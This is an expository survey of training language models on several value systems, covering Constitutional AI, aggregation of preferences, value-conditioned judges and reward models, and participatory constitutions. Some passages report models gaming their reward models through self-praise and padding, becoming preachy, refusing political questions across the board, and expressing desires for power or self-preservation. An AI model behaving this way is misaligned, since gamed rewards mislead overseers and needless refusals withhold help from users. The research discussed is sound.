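# Training language models on several value systems: value-conditioned judges and multiple constitutions

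## AI feedback, constitutions and steerable models

AI feedback is a way of training a language model on its own verdicts or those of another model. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the signal for post-training comes from human annotators, who read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. With AI feedback, developers instead give a language model a written list of principles, called a constitution, and ask it which answer fits the principles better.

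People disagree about what such a list should contain, so some research tries to adapt the same training methods to more than one value system. Some researchers tell the model that judges responses whose values to apply. Others write separate constitutions for different communities, or train a model to match target scores on named attributes, as in the SteerLM method.

### From written principles to a trained model

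*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic procedure. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests without using human labels for harm. They started with a model that had already been trained with human feedback to be helpful, and that also helped with harmful requests.

In the first stage, the model critiques and revises its own answers. The researchers give it a prompt meant to draw out a bad answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then use a pre-written instruction to have the model identify what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that the answer invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They use a second instruction to have it rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the idea. The researchers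 ran four such rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the revised answers.

In the second stage, the model from the first stage writes two answers to a prompt, and a judge, which is a language model prompted to compare answers, evaluates them. The judge receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One of the principles is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers use the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the label, so a comparison can come out at 70 to 30 instead of as an outright win for one answer. Training on these graded labels worked much better than training on all-or-nothing ones.

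The comparisons are then used to train a reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model. This is another language model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Its training data combined the judge's 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt.

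In this second stage, the principles appear only in the judge's prompt. The reward model learns from the judge's labels, and the policy learns from the reward model's scores, so the principles affect the finished model indirectly.

In the inventors' own tests of the method, crowdworkers rated models trained on AI feedback as more harmless than those trained on human labels for harm, and the models trained on AI feedback rarely evaded questions. With too much training, they became preachy and added stock phrases of reassurance to most answers to hostile prompts. Lee and colleagues later used an off-the-shelf model as the judge and got results close to those of human feedback on summarisation and dialogue, according to the literature review in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026).

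It is less clear how detailed the constitution needs to be. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, reduced it to roughly one instruction, to do what is best for humanity, and obtained a model almost as harmless as one trained on principles aimed at specific harms. They also noted that such a short constitution leaves important normative questions to the judge, and that nobody can inspect how the judge answers them. Anthropic has since moved in the opposite direction, replacing its list of standalone principles in January 2026 with a long document that gives reasons for the values it wants in its assistant, Claude. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, described the change as a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. Claude now uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of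 possible responses, so a later form of the 2022 loop is still in use.

That document covers all of the company's general-access models. Bai and colleagues had said that they picked their 16 principles ad hoc, for research purposes. They thought developers should adapt such principles to the place where a model will be used, and that a larger set of stakeholders should rewrite them, but they did not say what to do when the stakeholders disagree.

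### What a single reward does with disagreement

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, the same for everybody. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the danger with an invented company whose chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Most come from well-off families and prefer answers about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college. Each customer's income affected their feedback, but the reward model never received income as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context.

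They also proved that, at least in an idealised case with unlimited data, the reward model merges conflicting labels by ranking answers by their Borda count. This measure from voting theory is how often, on average, people prefer an answer to its rivals.

This rule can rank a compromise above an option that more people like best. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their made-up figures, 50 per cent of people want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep current access. If we also assume that exemptions are the second choice of people at either end, and that people in the middle split evenly over theirs, broad expansion beats exemptions in 50 per cent of comparisons and current access in 65 per cent, an average of 57.5. Exemptions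 score 50 and 80, an average of 65, and come first. Even if support for broad expansion rose to 55 per cent at the expense of exemptions, exemptions would still win by 62.5 to 61.25.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count generally favours answers that few people object to over answers that divide people. They add that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training, which amounts to a different rule that counts head-to-head victories. Broad expansion would win the 55 per cent case under that rule. Either rule still puts one answer on top for everyone, and later training can turn a small lead in score into a large lead in probability.

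A city council may want a drafting tool to produce a compromise, but a compromise is much less useful to a resident who asks for help arguing that the streets should stay open to cars.

Replacing the annotators with an AI judge does not remove the problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is already the product of aggregation, since somebody had to choose among principles and has to settle their conflicts. Constitutional AI also has a hidden context of its own, because the judge receives different principles for different comparisons and the reward model is not given them. This does little harm while all the principles concern harmlessness. If they came from communities that disagree, the reward model would blend them much as it blends annotators' preferences.

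One remedy is to make the hidden context explicit. A value-conditioned judge receives the answers along with a value profile, which describes what some person or group values, and its verdicts should change when the profile changes. A reward model can take the same extra input. Each score is then linked to the values used to produce it, and the policy can in principle learn different behaviour for different profiles.

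### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "serving more than one value system", which later work has largely adopted. The car-free streets example shows how much they differ.

A model has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Such a model would lay out all three positions when asked about the streets. The difficulty is who decides which answers the window includes. If it is too wide, fringe views gain undeserved standing. Sorensen and colleagues thought that RLHF might produce this behaviour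 only by accident, where users happened to like it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) has since described training a single small model directly for this behaviour.

Steerable pluralism is the ability to answer faithfully from a perspective that someone names. A model told to put access for people with limited mobility first should apply that priority to the streets and reason from it consistently. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond to the name of a demographic group with a stereotype, so its answer can change a lot without getting any closer to what members of the group think. Somebody must also decide which perspectives people can request. Sorensen and colleagues, for instance, would allow developers to rule out hate speech.

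Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If asked about the streets many times, it would favour broad expansion in half of its replies, the exemptions in three out of ten and current access in two out of ten. This is useful for simulating a survey but poorly suited to customer service. It also requires choosing a population, and a model can match that population overall while misrepresenting groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one 80 per cent in favour of some option and the other 20 per cent. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would still reproduce the overall figure of 50 per cent.

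Sorensen and colleagues suspected that post-training damages this third kind, and offered some early evidence. They compared models' answers to survey questions with those of the US public, using a distance measure on which zero is a perfect match. For Gemma, a small Google model, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after post-training. It also rose for nearly all the other models they tested. Those models are now old and the questions were multiple-choice, so the result is more a starting point for research than a measurement of current systems.

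A judge that receives a value profile is most directly relevant to steerable pluralism, because the profile is a named perspective. A set of constitutions can serve any of the three kinds of pluralism, depending on whether the developer combines them into one answer, lets the user pick one, or samples among them.

### Default and steerability

Many tests of a model's values ask it a neutral question and record the answer. This measures the model's default, which is how it answers when the prompt specifies no perspective. Steerability, the model's ability to act on a given perspective when told to, is a separate property.

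Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain the difference using a recipe as an example. An assistant does no great harm by suggesting a dish with meat or dairy to someone who hasn't mentioned their diet, but it should suggest a different dish once it learns that the user is vegan. A narrow default is acceptable, and often useful, as long as the user can override it.

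A model can therefore fail in two ways. In default collapse, its answers to neutral prompts mostly express one perspective. In steerability loss, instructions to adopt another perspective stop working well, so that perspective appears only under stronger or less natural prompting, or not at all. Both come in degrees, and Dierking and colleagues stress that neither implies the other. A model might recommend broad car-free zones whenever it is asked the question without further instructions, yet still write an excellent case for current access on request. Another might vary its answers to the same question but fail to follow a stated priority.

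For a developer serving several communities, a model's steerability is usually more valuable than its default behavior. Dierking and colleagues observe that if models were perfectly steerable, many problems of serving different people would come down to working out who the user is and what they value, and putting that in the prompt. The default still matters because some users will never state a perspective, and they will get whatever behavior the developer's training left in place.

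### Where stated values can be lost

Suppose a disability organisation wants a model that prioritises access for people with limited mobility, and writes that down as a principle. Some of what the organisation means can already be lost in the writing, because one sentence does not settle whether a taxi driver collecting a disabled passenger may enter a car-free street, or what to do when the exemption slows an ambulance. In cases the principle does not cover, the judge's verdict will depend on something other than what the organisation wrote.

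Judge fidelity is the degree to which a judge's verdicts follow the values it was given rather than its own leanings. Some of these leanings have nothing to do with values. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* cites findings that language-model judges favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers they wrote themselves.

Even if the judge applies an organisation's principle faithfully, the trained model may not follow it. The reward model may blend that principle with those of other organisations, or the policy may learn a style that scores well, as the over-trained models of 2022 did with reassuring phrases.

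Finally, the finished model may apply the priority only when a prompt states it, or it may have become hard to steer towards the priority at all. An answer that leaves out wheelchair users could result from a failure at any of the four points, so rewriting the principle will help only if the principle was at fault.

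## How a value system is written down for a judge

The disability organisation in the earlier example wants a city's car-free streets to stay usable for people with limited mobility. Before a judge can score answers by that view, somebody has to put it into words or numbers. The organisation could do this in at least four ways.

| Form | How the organisation might state its view |
|---|---|
| General principle | Choose the answer that better respects the dignity of disabled people. |
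| Specific principles | Choose the answer that lets taxis with disabled passengers into car-free streets. Choose the answer that does not require a permit for each trip. |
| Survey answers as sentences | Most members say that reaching the shops by car matters more to them than quiet streets. Most members also say that the city has too much traffic. |
| Numerical targets | Access for people with limited mobility: 9 out of 10. Less traffic: 6 out of 10. |

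Given only the general principle, one judge might conclude that dignity requires exemptions for cars and another that it requires better buses, even though the members may have firm views on which they want.

Specific principles settle the cases their writers anticipated. They leave out the reasons, so when a resident asks about something new, such as mobility scooters, a judge has little basis for deciding.

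Survey answers stay closer to what the members said. Researchers have built value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. But a survey covers only the questions its designers asked, and the phrase "most members" could mean 51 per cent or 95. The judge must also work out which response people with these opinions would prefer.

Numbers are the easiest form to adjust and compare. However, a score of 9 means little without examples of answers that deserve it, and no score can express the view that taxis may enter but private cars may not.

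### General and specific principles

Kundu and colleagues compared the first two forms. They wrote one list with four principles against each of five traits they considered risky in an AI system, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, and another with nine principles about the good of humanity. A judge labelled the same pairs of answers under each list, and the researchers trained one reward model on each set of labels, so only the principles differed. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmless answer above a risky one.

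The general list did nearly as well as the specific one on some traits. It did worst on a model's insistence on having its own identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity than the others. If so, a general principle works least well for concerns that a judge would not derive from it, which may often include a community's more distinctive concerns. The general list worked on these traits only with the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters.

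The assistants trained on the general list also declined to take a view on nearly every question about politics, religion and ethics, such as whether they would say that their country should welcome immigrants. Nobody had written this habit down, and none of the nine principles mentions politics. The habit may have developed because several of the principles, and the training questions, concern an AI system's own preferences.

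### How the wording matters

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of changing a principle's wording. They collected rules from earlier constitutions, a public consultation and psychological research. They then had a language model rewrite each rule twice, first as a statement about what the assistant should do and then as an instruction to a judge. For example, a rule against sharing users' personal data became "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information". They had to correct about one rewrite in nine. In one case, they changed an instruction to choose the response that "seems like a friend" so that it asked for the response that makes the assistant seem like a friend.

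A small judge, Llama-3-8B, applied the resulting 185 principles one at a time to 1,800 conversations. Its choices matched those of human annotators 57.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Positive wording ("most reliable") raised the odds of a match by 27 per cent over negative wording ("least unreliable"). Principles that described an action worked slightly better than those that named a trait.

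The result changed when they trained one model on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and another on a subset of 15. For each principle, Llama-3-8B judged whether the trained model's answer or a baseline model's fitted it better. The trained models did best on negatively worded principles. The model trained on all 58 won 63 per cent of comparisons on the principle about avoiding aggression, but only 25 per cent on a positively worded one about putting humanity first. Averaged over all the principles, both models won about 46 per cent, so they were slightly worse than the baseline by the standards of their own constitution.

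Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear rules about what to avoid more easily than abstract ideals, but their data cannot fully separate the effect of a principle's wording from that of its subject. Most of the negative principles that did well concerned caution or cultural sensitivity, while most of the positive ones that did badly concerned ethics and rights. The principle with the lowest score was a negative one about ethics. The first experiment also rewards agreement with annotators in general, which is the wrong target for a community whose views differ from the average. The safest lesson for a drafter is that a principle can work well in a judge's prompt and still have little effect on the trained model, so it needs testing in both.

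The shorter constitution, with 15 principles, did about as well as the full one. The model trained on it more often resisted attempts to get around its safety training (68 per cent against 58) but did slightly worse on a test of misuse. The researchers shortened the list by dropping principles that led the judge to pick the same answers as other principles did. If a community's constitution is shortened this way, it may lose a principle that members regard as quite different from the others, because the judge picked the same answers with either one.

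### Inferring principles from choices

A community may have no written principles at all, but its members may have compared many pairs of answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turn such comparisons back into a constitution. They look for a short list of principles that lets a judge reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. Their method has five steps:

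1. A language model sees each pair of answers and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The researchers convert the principles into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and group similar ones.
3. They keep one principle from each group at random.
4. A judge applies each remaining principle to every pair, or marks it as irrelevant to that pair, and the researchers compare the results with the original choices.
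5. They discard principles that do not help, or that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs, and rank the rest by correct minus incorrect verdicts. The top few form the constitution.

A constitution can be tested by giving all of it to a judge and counting how many of the original labels the judge reproduces. The hardest version of this test used ordinary human preferences with every label reversed, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. The constitutions were derived from 65 pairs and tested on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66 per cent with one. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a constitution that conveys a set of preferences to one judge may not convey them to another.

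Findeis and colleagues also tried the method on groups of people. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people from many backgrounds compared models' answers, often on controversial topics. They picked two groups, each born in a different part of the world, whose opinion of one model was unusual. The constitution derived from each group's choices improved the judge's predictions for that group but not for the other. Judging by the constitutions, one group seemed to want concise answers and the other often wanted more detail. That could help a developer, but it is little evidence of what either group values. The samples were also small, at 30 and 80 comparisons, and the researchers tested each constitution on the same comparisons they had derived it from.

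Findeis and colleagues state that reproducing people's choices does not show why people made them, since different constitutions can fit the same data equally well. Some of their constitutions included a rule to prefer wordy or redundant answers, which the annotators probably never intended. A community that adopted such a constitution without reading it closely would turn an accidental pattern in its members' choices into a principle.

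### Starting from people's reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a choice can hide the reason for it. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase the concern in English. The other is longer and asks what the two words mean. An annotator preferred the longer answer and wrote that the first sounded snarky and dismissive. A model that saw only the choice might instead infer a principle in favour of detail.

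Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from what people wrote in two datasets. In HelpSteer2, annotators explained their choices between answers. In PRISM's survey, people stated what principles an AI system should follow, before they talked to any model. Bell and colleagues included the survey because people comparing answers rarely mention a principle that the model already obeys. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7 per cent of the HelpSteer2 explanations and 11.5 per cent of the PRISM statements.

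A language model splits both kinds of text into separate principles. The researchers group similar principles and have the model summarise the most central ones in each group. For the PRISM statements, they use a grouping method meant to represent every sizeable body of opinion. They then take five principles from each source, choosing the HelpSteer2 principles by how well they predict annotators' choices and the PRISM ones by how closely the statements in each group agree. A minority's concern can therefore be represented in the groups but left out of the final five.

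Bell and colleagues showed 51 people the resulting constitution next to one they had made with Inverse Constitutional AI. Forty-one preferred the grounded constitution for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 favoured it, 2 favoured the inferred one and 6 rated them equal. The result was closer on whether a diverse community could reasonably accept the constitution, with 25 favouring the grounded one, 10 favouring the inferred one and 16 rating them equal.

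The large margins are not surprising, because the two texts cover such different subjects. All ten inferred principles are about giving clear, polite, detailed and relevant answers, whereas the grounded list includes avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias. But only the grounded method used the PRISM statements, so the survey is mostly evidence that asking people about their values helps, and much weaker evidence on whether written reasons improve on bare choices. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the inferred principles scored slightly higher on every measure, though mostly within the margin of error. People seem to have cared about what the list covered as a whole.

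The researchers then trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, with a version of Bai and colleagues' procedure. The copies scored nearly the same on tests of general knowledge and social bias, but they behaved quite differently on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model trained on the inferred constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 37 per cent of its answers and used slurs in 3 per cent, compared with 11 per cent and none for the other model. The text of the constitution therefore did affect the finished model, though the effect barely showed up in the standard tests. The researchers coded these answers themselves, and a second person checked only some of them, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

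Bell and colleagues call the output of their method a candidate constitution. None of the people whose statements went into it had seen the final principles, and the researchers think those people should discuss and ratify the principles before anyone trains a model on them.

### Drafting with participants

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that principles written by a company for use everywhere lack the shared experience and debate that give rules authority in a particular political community. He proposes that citizens help write a constitution through assemblies, hearings and online consultations, and that developers be required to use it for every frontier model operating in the jurisdiction. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public have already proposed and voted on principles.

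A single public document still needs a way to handle disagreement among citizens. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) suggest writing the disagreement into the document. They have in mind national models, such as one Denmark might build, with a constitution that people repeatedly draft, test and revise. Citizens would propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide.

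The committee would give each provision one of three marks. A settled provision has no serious opposition. A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version, all with the same standing, and a record of who supports each and why. An underdetermined provision leaves a matter open until it is known where the model will operate, for instance because laws differ between countries. The committee would check three things before marking a provision as contested, to keep the mark from being applied to everything: that the disagreement has survived informed discussion, that it is about values more than facts, and that it divides social groups and not just individuals.

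A city might decide that ambulances can always enter its car-free streets, but record two versions of the rule for private cars. A judge would still need to know which version to apply. Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to developers, who could present both versions, use the main one as a default, or refer the question to a human.

Beltoft and colleagues tested whether a hostile group could take over the process. Their computer simulation had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. Some citizens were attackers, who either proposed harmful provisions or flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. A run counted as a success if at least 90 per cent of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95 per cent of runs succeeded as long as attackers made up no more than 55 per cent of citizens when they proposed harmful provisions, or 80 per cent when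 they flooded the committee.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that no developer acts in bad faith. When developers hold half the seats and 55 per cent of citizens are hostile, nearly three quarters of the committee is still honest. When developers held only a quarter of the seats and at least three quarters of citizens were hostile, almost everything the committee adopted was harmful. The protection thus comes largely from giving power to developers instead of citizens, a drawback that Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge. In the simulation, every provision also has a correct label, harmful or harmless, and there are no separate social groups. It therefore tests whether the process keeps out harmful provisions, but not whether a minority would get a fair hearing. Even with no attackers, the committee fell behind and ended with an average of 465 items waiting.

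Their starting point for Denmark is more a list of sources than a finished text. For values, they cite a 2016 survey of 300,000 Danes, who ranked the welfare society, freedom, trust, equality before the law and gender equality highest. For norms, meaning what those values require in practice, they suggest international AI guidelines and the professional ethics of fields such as medicine, journalism and social work. European and Danish law sets a minimum the constitution must meet. Most of the remaining drafting is on the norms, because a judge can do little with "trust" until someone explains what it requires of, for example, a chatbot in a benefits office.

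### When the categories themselves are in dispute

All these methods let people choose among principles, but each principle already relies on certain concepts. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that a system can offer many viewpoints and still impose one description of the world on all of them. In what he calls ontological flattening, developers turn a disputed idea into a fixed category, present it as neutral, and give the people affected no way to challenge it.

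One of Mushkani's examples involves images of streets rather than constitutions. Researchers asked residents to rate how inclusive certain streets were, trained a model on the ratings and applied it to around 45,000 photographs. The participants had connected inclusivity with accessibility, activity, acceptance, safety and belonging. Mushkani warns that the model can shift the meaning of inclusivity towards how attractive a street looks, because a photograph shows very little about whether people feel accepted there. Asking more residents for ratings would not solve this, because the model's only input would still be photographs.

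The disability organisation could have the same problem. Its principle refers to "people with limited mobility", and a judge may take that to mean only wheelchair users and overlook someone with chronic pain who can walk only on some days. Ten principles about access would not help that person if all ten used the phrase in the narrow sense. The automated methods add another risk, because a language model that groups and summarises people's statements may merge ideas that those people wanted to keep separate.

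Drafters can reply that any usable text has to simplify. Mushkani accepts this if developers limit the text's scope, explain their choices, record known disagreements and let people seek changes. Drafters can meet those conditions by publishing the reasons for each category and the alternatives they rejected, and by naming someone who must respond to objections. They can also apply Beltoft and colleagues' contested mark to definitions, so that the document keeps both a broad and a narrow meaning of "limited mobility".

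That last remedy may not help people whom the existing categories overlook, because the committee grants the mark only if a disagreement belongs to a recognisable social group, and they may find it hard to show that they are one. Mushkani would exclude categories that deny some people equal standing, such as a notion of safety that treats the presence of marginalised people as a danger, provided that the drafters give their reasons and allow an appeal. His evidence comes from his own related projects on urban images, and he has not tested whether rights to revise categories lead to better systems. Such rights would certainly take time and money, and he warns that communities can tire of repeated consultation, especially when it is unpaid.

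## How a judge is made to score by stated values

The simplest way to apply a community's written values is to put them in the prompt of an ordinary language model. Bai and colleagues laid out their judge's prompt like an exam question ending with "The answer is:" and put a few solved examples before it to show the model the format.

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to one, which gives the graded label described earlier, called a soft label.

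### The same answers under two value statements

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the city should let taxis into its car-free streets. Answer A recommends allowing taxis that carry passengers who cannot walk far. Answer B recommends keeping all motor traffic out and adding benches and a bus stop at each entrance. A judge compares the answers twice, once with a statement from the disability organisation and once with a statement from a residents' association. The figures here are invented.

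| Value statement | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer that makes the streets easier to reach for people with limited mobility. | 0.60 | 0.15 | 80 per cent A, 20 per cent B |
| Choose the answer that does more to keep traffic out of the streets. | 0.18 | 0.42 | 30 per cent A, 70 per cent B |

In the first row, 0.25 went to words other than "A" and "B". Dividing 0.60 by the remaining 0.75 gives 80 per cent.

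These labels then go into the training data for a standard reward model, which scores each answer separately. During training, the gap between two answers' scores predicts the label. If A scores d higher than B, the predicted share for A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), so a gap of zero means 50 per cent and a gap of 1.4 means 80 per cent.

Training on the disability organisation's label alone would therefore put A ahead by about 1.4, while training on the association's alone would put B ahead by about 0.85. If the data includes both labels but not the statements behind them, the reward model is trained on two conflicting labels for the same pair of answers. Its best prediction is their average, 55 per cent for A, which puts A ahead by only 0.2. The association would then get a chatbot that leans slightly towards letting taxis in, although it asked for the opposite.

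The conflict disappears if the reward model, unlike the one in Constitutional AI, also receives the value statement used to produce each label. It can then learn to score A higher under one statement and B higher under the other.

Soft labels can also lose information about how strong a preference is. Bai and colleagues had the judge reason in writing before it answered. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by limiting every label to between 40 and 60 per cent. But labels of 65 and 99 per cent then both become 60, so a community's mild preferences would count as much as its firmest ones.

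### Giving the principles to the reward model

In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built what they called an instructable reward model. It takes a question, an answer and a list of principles, and returns one score.

To make the training data, the researchers had a language model write two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts and then judge the answers under each principle separately. The score for a principle is the log probability of "A" minus the log probability of "B". They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, to cancel any bias towards an answer because of its position. In the car-free example, A would score about 1.4 on access and −0.85 on traffic.

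Each training example then combines a pair of answers with a random selection of principles, and the principle with the largest difference in score decides the label. If an example listed both value statements, the label would favour A, because 1.4 is further from zero than −0.85. Sun and colleagues also wrote an opposite for each principle and used some of these at random. For instance, the opposite of their principle on conciseness is that the response should avoid addressing the task. A reward model cannot fit such data just by preferring generally good answers, so it has to use the principles.

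The rule about the largest difference is convenient but questionable as a way to combine values, because the decision depends on the principle on which the judge finds the clearest difference between the answers, and that may not be the principle that matters most to anyone. A similar rule is still in use. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* describes a method of labelling safety data that selects, for each pair of answers, the rules on which they differ most.

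When Sun and colleagues trained an assistant with this reward model, they drew three principles at random for each prompt, from a list that differed from the one used to train the reward model. The assistant learned to earn high scores by praising its own answers, offering general advice instead of solutions, and adding unneeded lessons after solving maths problems. To correct these habits, Sun and colleagues wrote a principle against each one and added it to the reward model's input, whereas developers would normally collect new human preferences. They continued with the same reward model and report that this worked very well.

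Reinforcement learning raised the score of their assistant, Dromedary-2, from 6.9 to 7.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions graded by GPT-4. Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat scored 6.9. Sun and colleagues report using no human preference labels to train Dromedary-2, but they first trained its reward model on 160,000 existing human comparisons, among other data.

The MT-Bench result shows that the method can produce a good general assistant. It is weak evidence that the reward model would correctly apply an unfamiliar value statement, because the test measures only the finished assistant's quality. Sun and colleagues report, as a proof of concept, that changing the principles could make the assistant more helpful, more honest or more harmless. But most users want all three, so this is easier than serving two groups who want opposite things.

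### Training judges for unfamiliar principles

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *RewardAnything* that nobody had systematically tested whether SALMON's reward model could follow new principles, and that neither the model nor its training data was available. They wrote 200 principles by hand, used 150 to train a judge and kept 50 for testing.

For each combination of principle and question, several language models wrote answers that tried to follow the principle. Four other models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored the answers from 1 to 5 and ranked them. To combine their verdicts, an algorithm searched for the longest ranking in which enough judges, for example three out of four, supported the order of every pair. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

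The judge they trained, RewardAnything, started as Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It receives the principle, the question and all the answers together, and writes out its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. Yu and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning. For each list, the model wrote 20 different evaluations, and training made the better ones more likely. Each evaluation earned a reward of

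0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × format.

The format part rewards complete and consistent output. The accuracy part compares the evaluation with the four models' combined verdict and penalises some errors more than others. If the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers brings a larger penalty than swapping the last two.

For the test, two people checked each combined verdict, and the researchers kept only those both accepted. This left 1,002 ranked lists under the 50 unseen principles. The results below are the share of pairs each judge ordered correctly.

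| Judge | Correct pairs (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 71.3 |
| Three standard reward models | 63.0 to 71.4 |

A small model can therefore learn to apply new principles about as well as a much larger one. But GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the four models that helped set the correct answers, and RewardAnything learned from verdicts by the same four. The test shows that RewardAnything agrees with those models about what a principle means, but a community that wrote the principle might not. The human check only reduces this problem, because the annotators were not the people whose values were at stake.

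The training method made a large difference. When Yu and colleagues trained the same model to imitate the correct evaluations, without reinforcement learning, it scored 62.3 per cent, worse than before training. They suggest it memorised its examples. RewardAnything's result also fell, to 73.9 per cent, when it had to give scores without reasoning first.

All 200 principles concern the content, structure, tone, logic or style of a text. One asks for gentle teasing, and the paper shows how the judge applied it to four replies to a user who wanted the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. A serious refusal received 1 out of 5, and a playful reply that warned against stealing received 5. A third reply began playfully but gave practical steps, and the judge gave it 2 for encouraging theft. The principle does not mention theft. Under its standing instructions, though, the judge should put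 the principle above general preferences but "should not endorse harmful content". Most communities would accept that limit, but they would need to know that the judge applies it in addition to their own constitution.

Yu and colleagues also studied how to word a principle that contains more than one goal. They used pairs of answers, one short and correct, the other long and incorrect. The judge picked the correct answer 82.5 per cent of the time when told to consider only correctness, and 81.6 per cent when told to use length only to break ties. It did notably worse when told to weigh the two equally. They conclude that drafters should rank their goals. The advice is sensible, but this experiment is poor evidence for it because the benchmark always counts the correct answer as the right choice, so a judge that followed an instruction to value length equally would lose points.

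In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) took their principles from real disagreements. They collected 10,794 comparisons in which users of a public website chose between two answers to creative or everyday questions. In a sample of 50, two other people found both answers acceptable in more than 92 per cent of cases, so the choices were mostly a matter of taste.

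GPT-4o received each question and its two answers, but not the user's choice, and wrote one set of criteria favouring the first answer and another favouring the second. Each pair then became two training examples with opposite labels, one with each set of criteria, like the two verdicts on car-free streets. A model trained on the users' choices without the criteria gets exactly half of a test balanced this way right, because it picks the same answer in both versions of a pair and that answer is correct in only one.

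Given the criteria, a customizable reward model of four billion parameters averaged 95.6 per cent on topics absent from its training data and 94.6 per cent on new kinds of criteria. GPT-4.1, prompted with the same criteria, averaged 84.6 and 83.3 per cent. Their scores were close when the criteria agreed with the original user's choice (97.0 against 95.7). Most of the difference came from criteria that contradicted that choice, especially when the researchers removed some criteria, added irrelevant ones, or replaced some with criteria that favoured the other answer.

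The scores are high partly because of how Jia and colleagues made the criteria. GPT-4o wrote them while comparing the two answers, so they cover the points on which those answers differ. A community writes its constitution before anyone has asked the question, so its principles will often fit the answers much less well. The tests with altered criteria address part of this problem, but they keep most of the original criteria for each pair.

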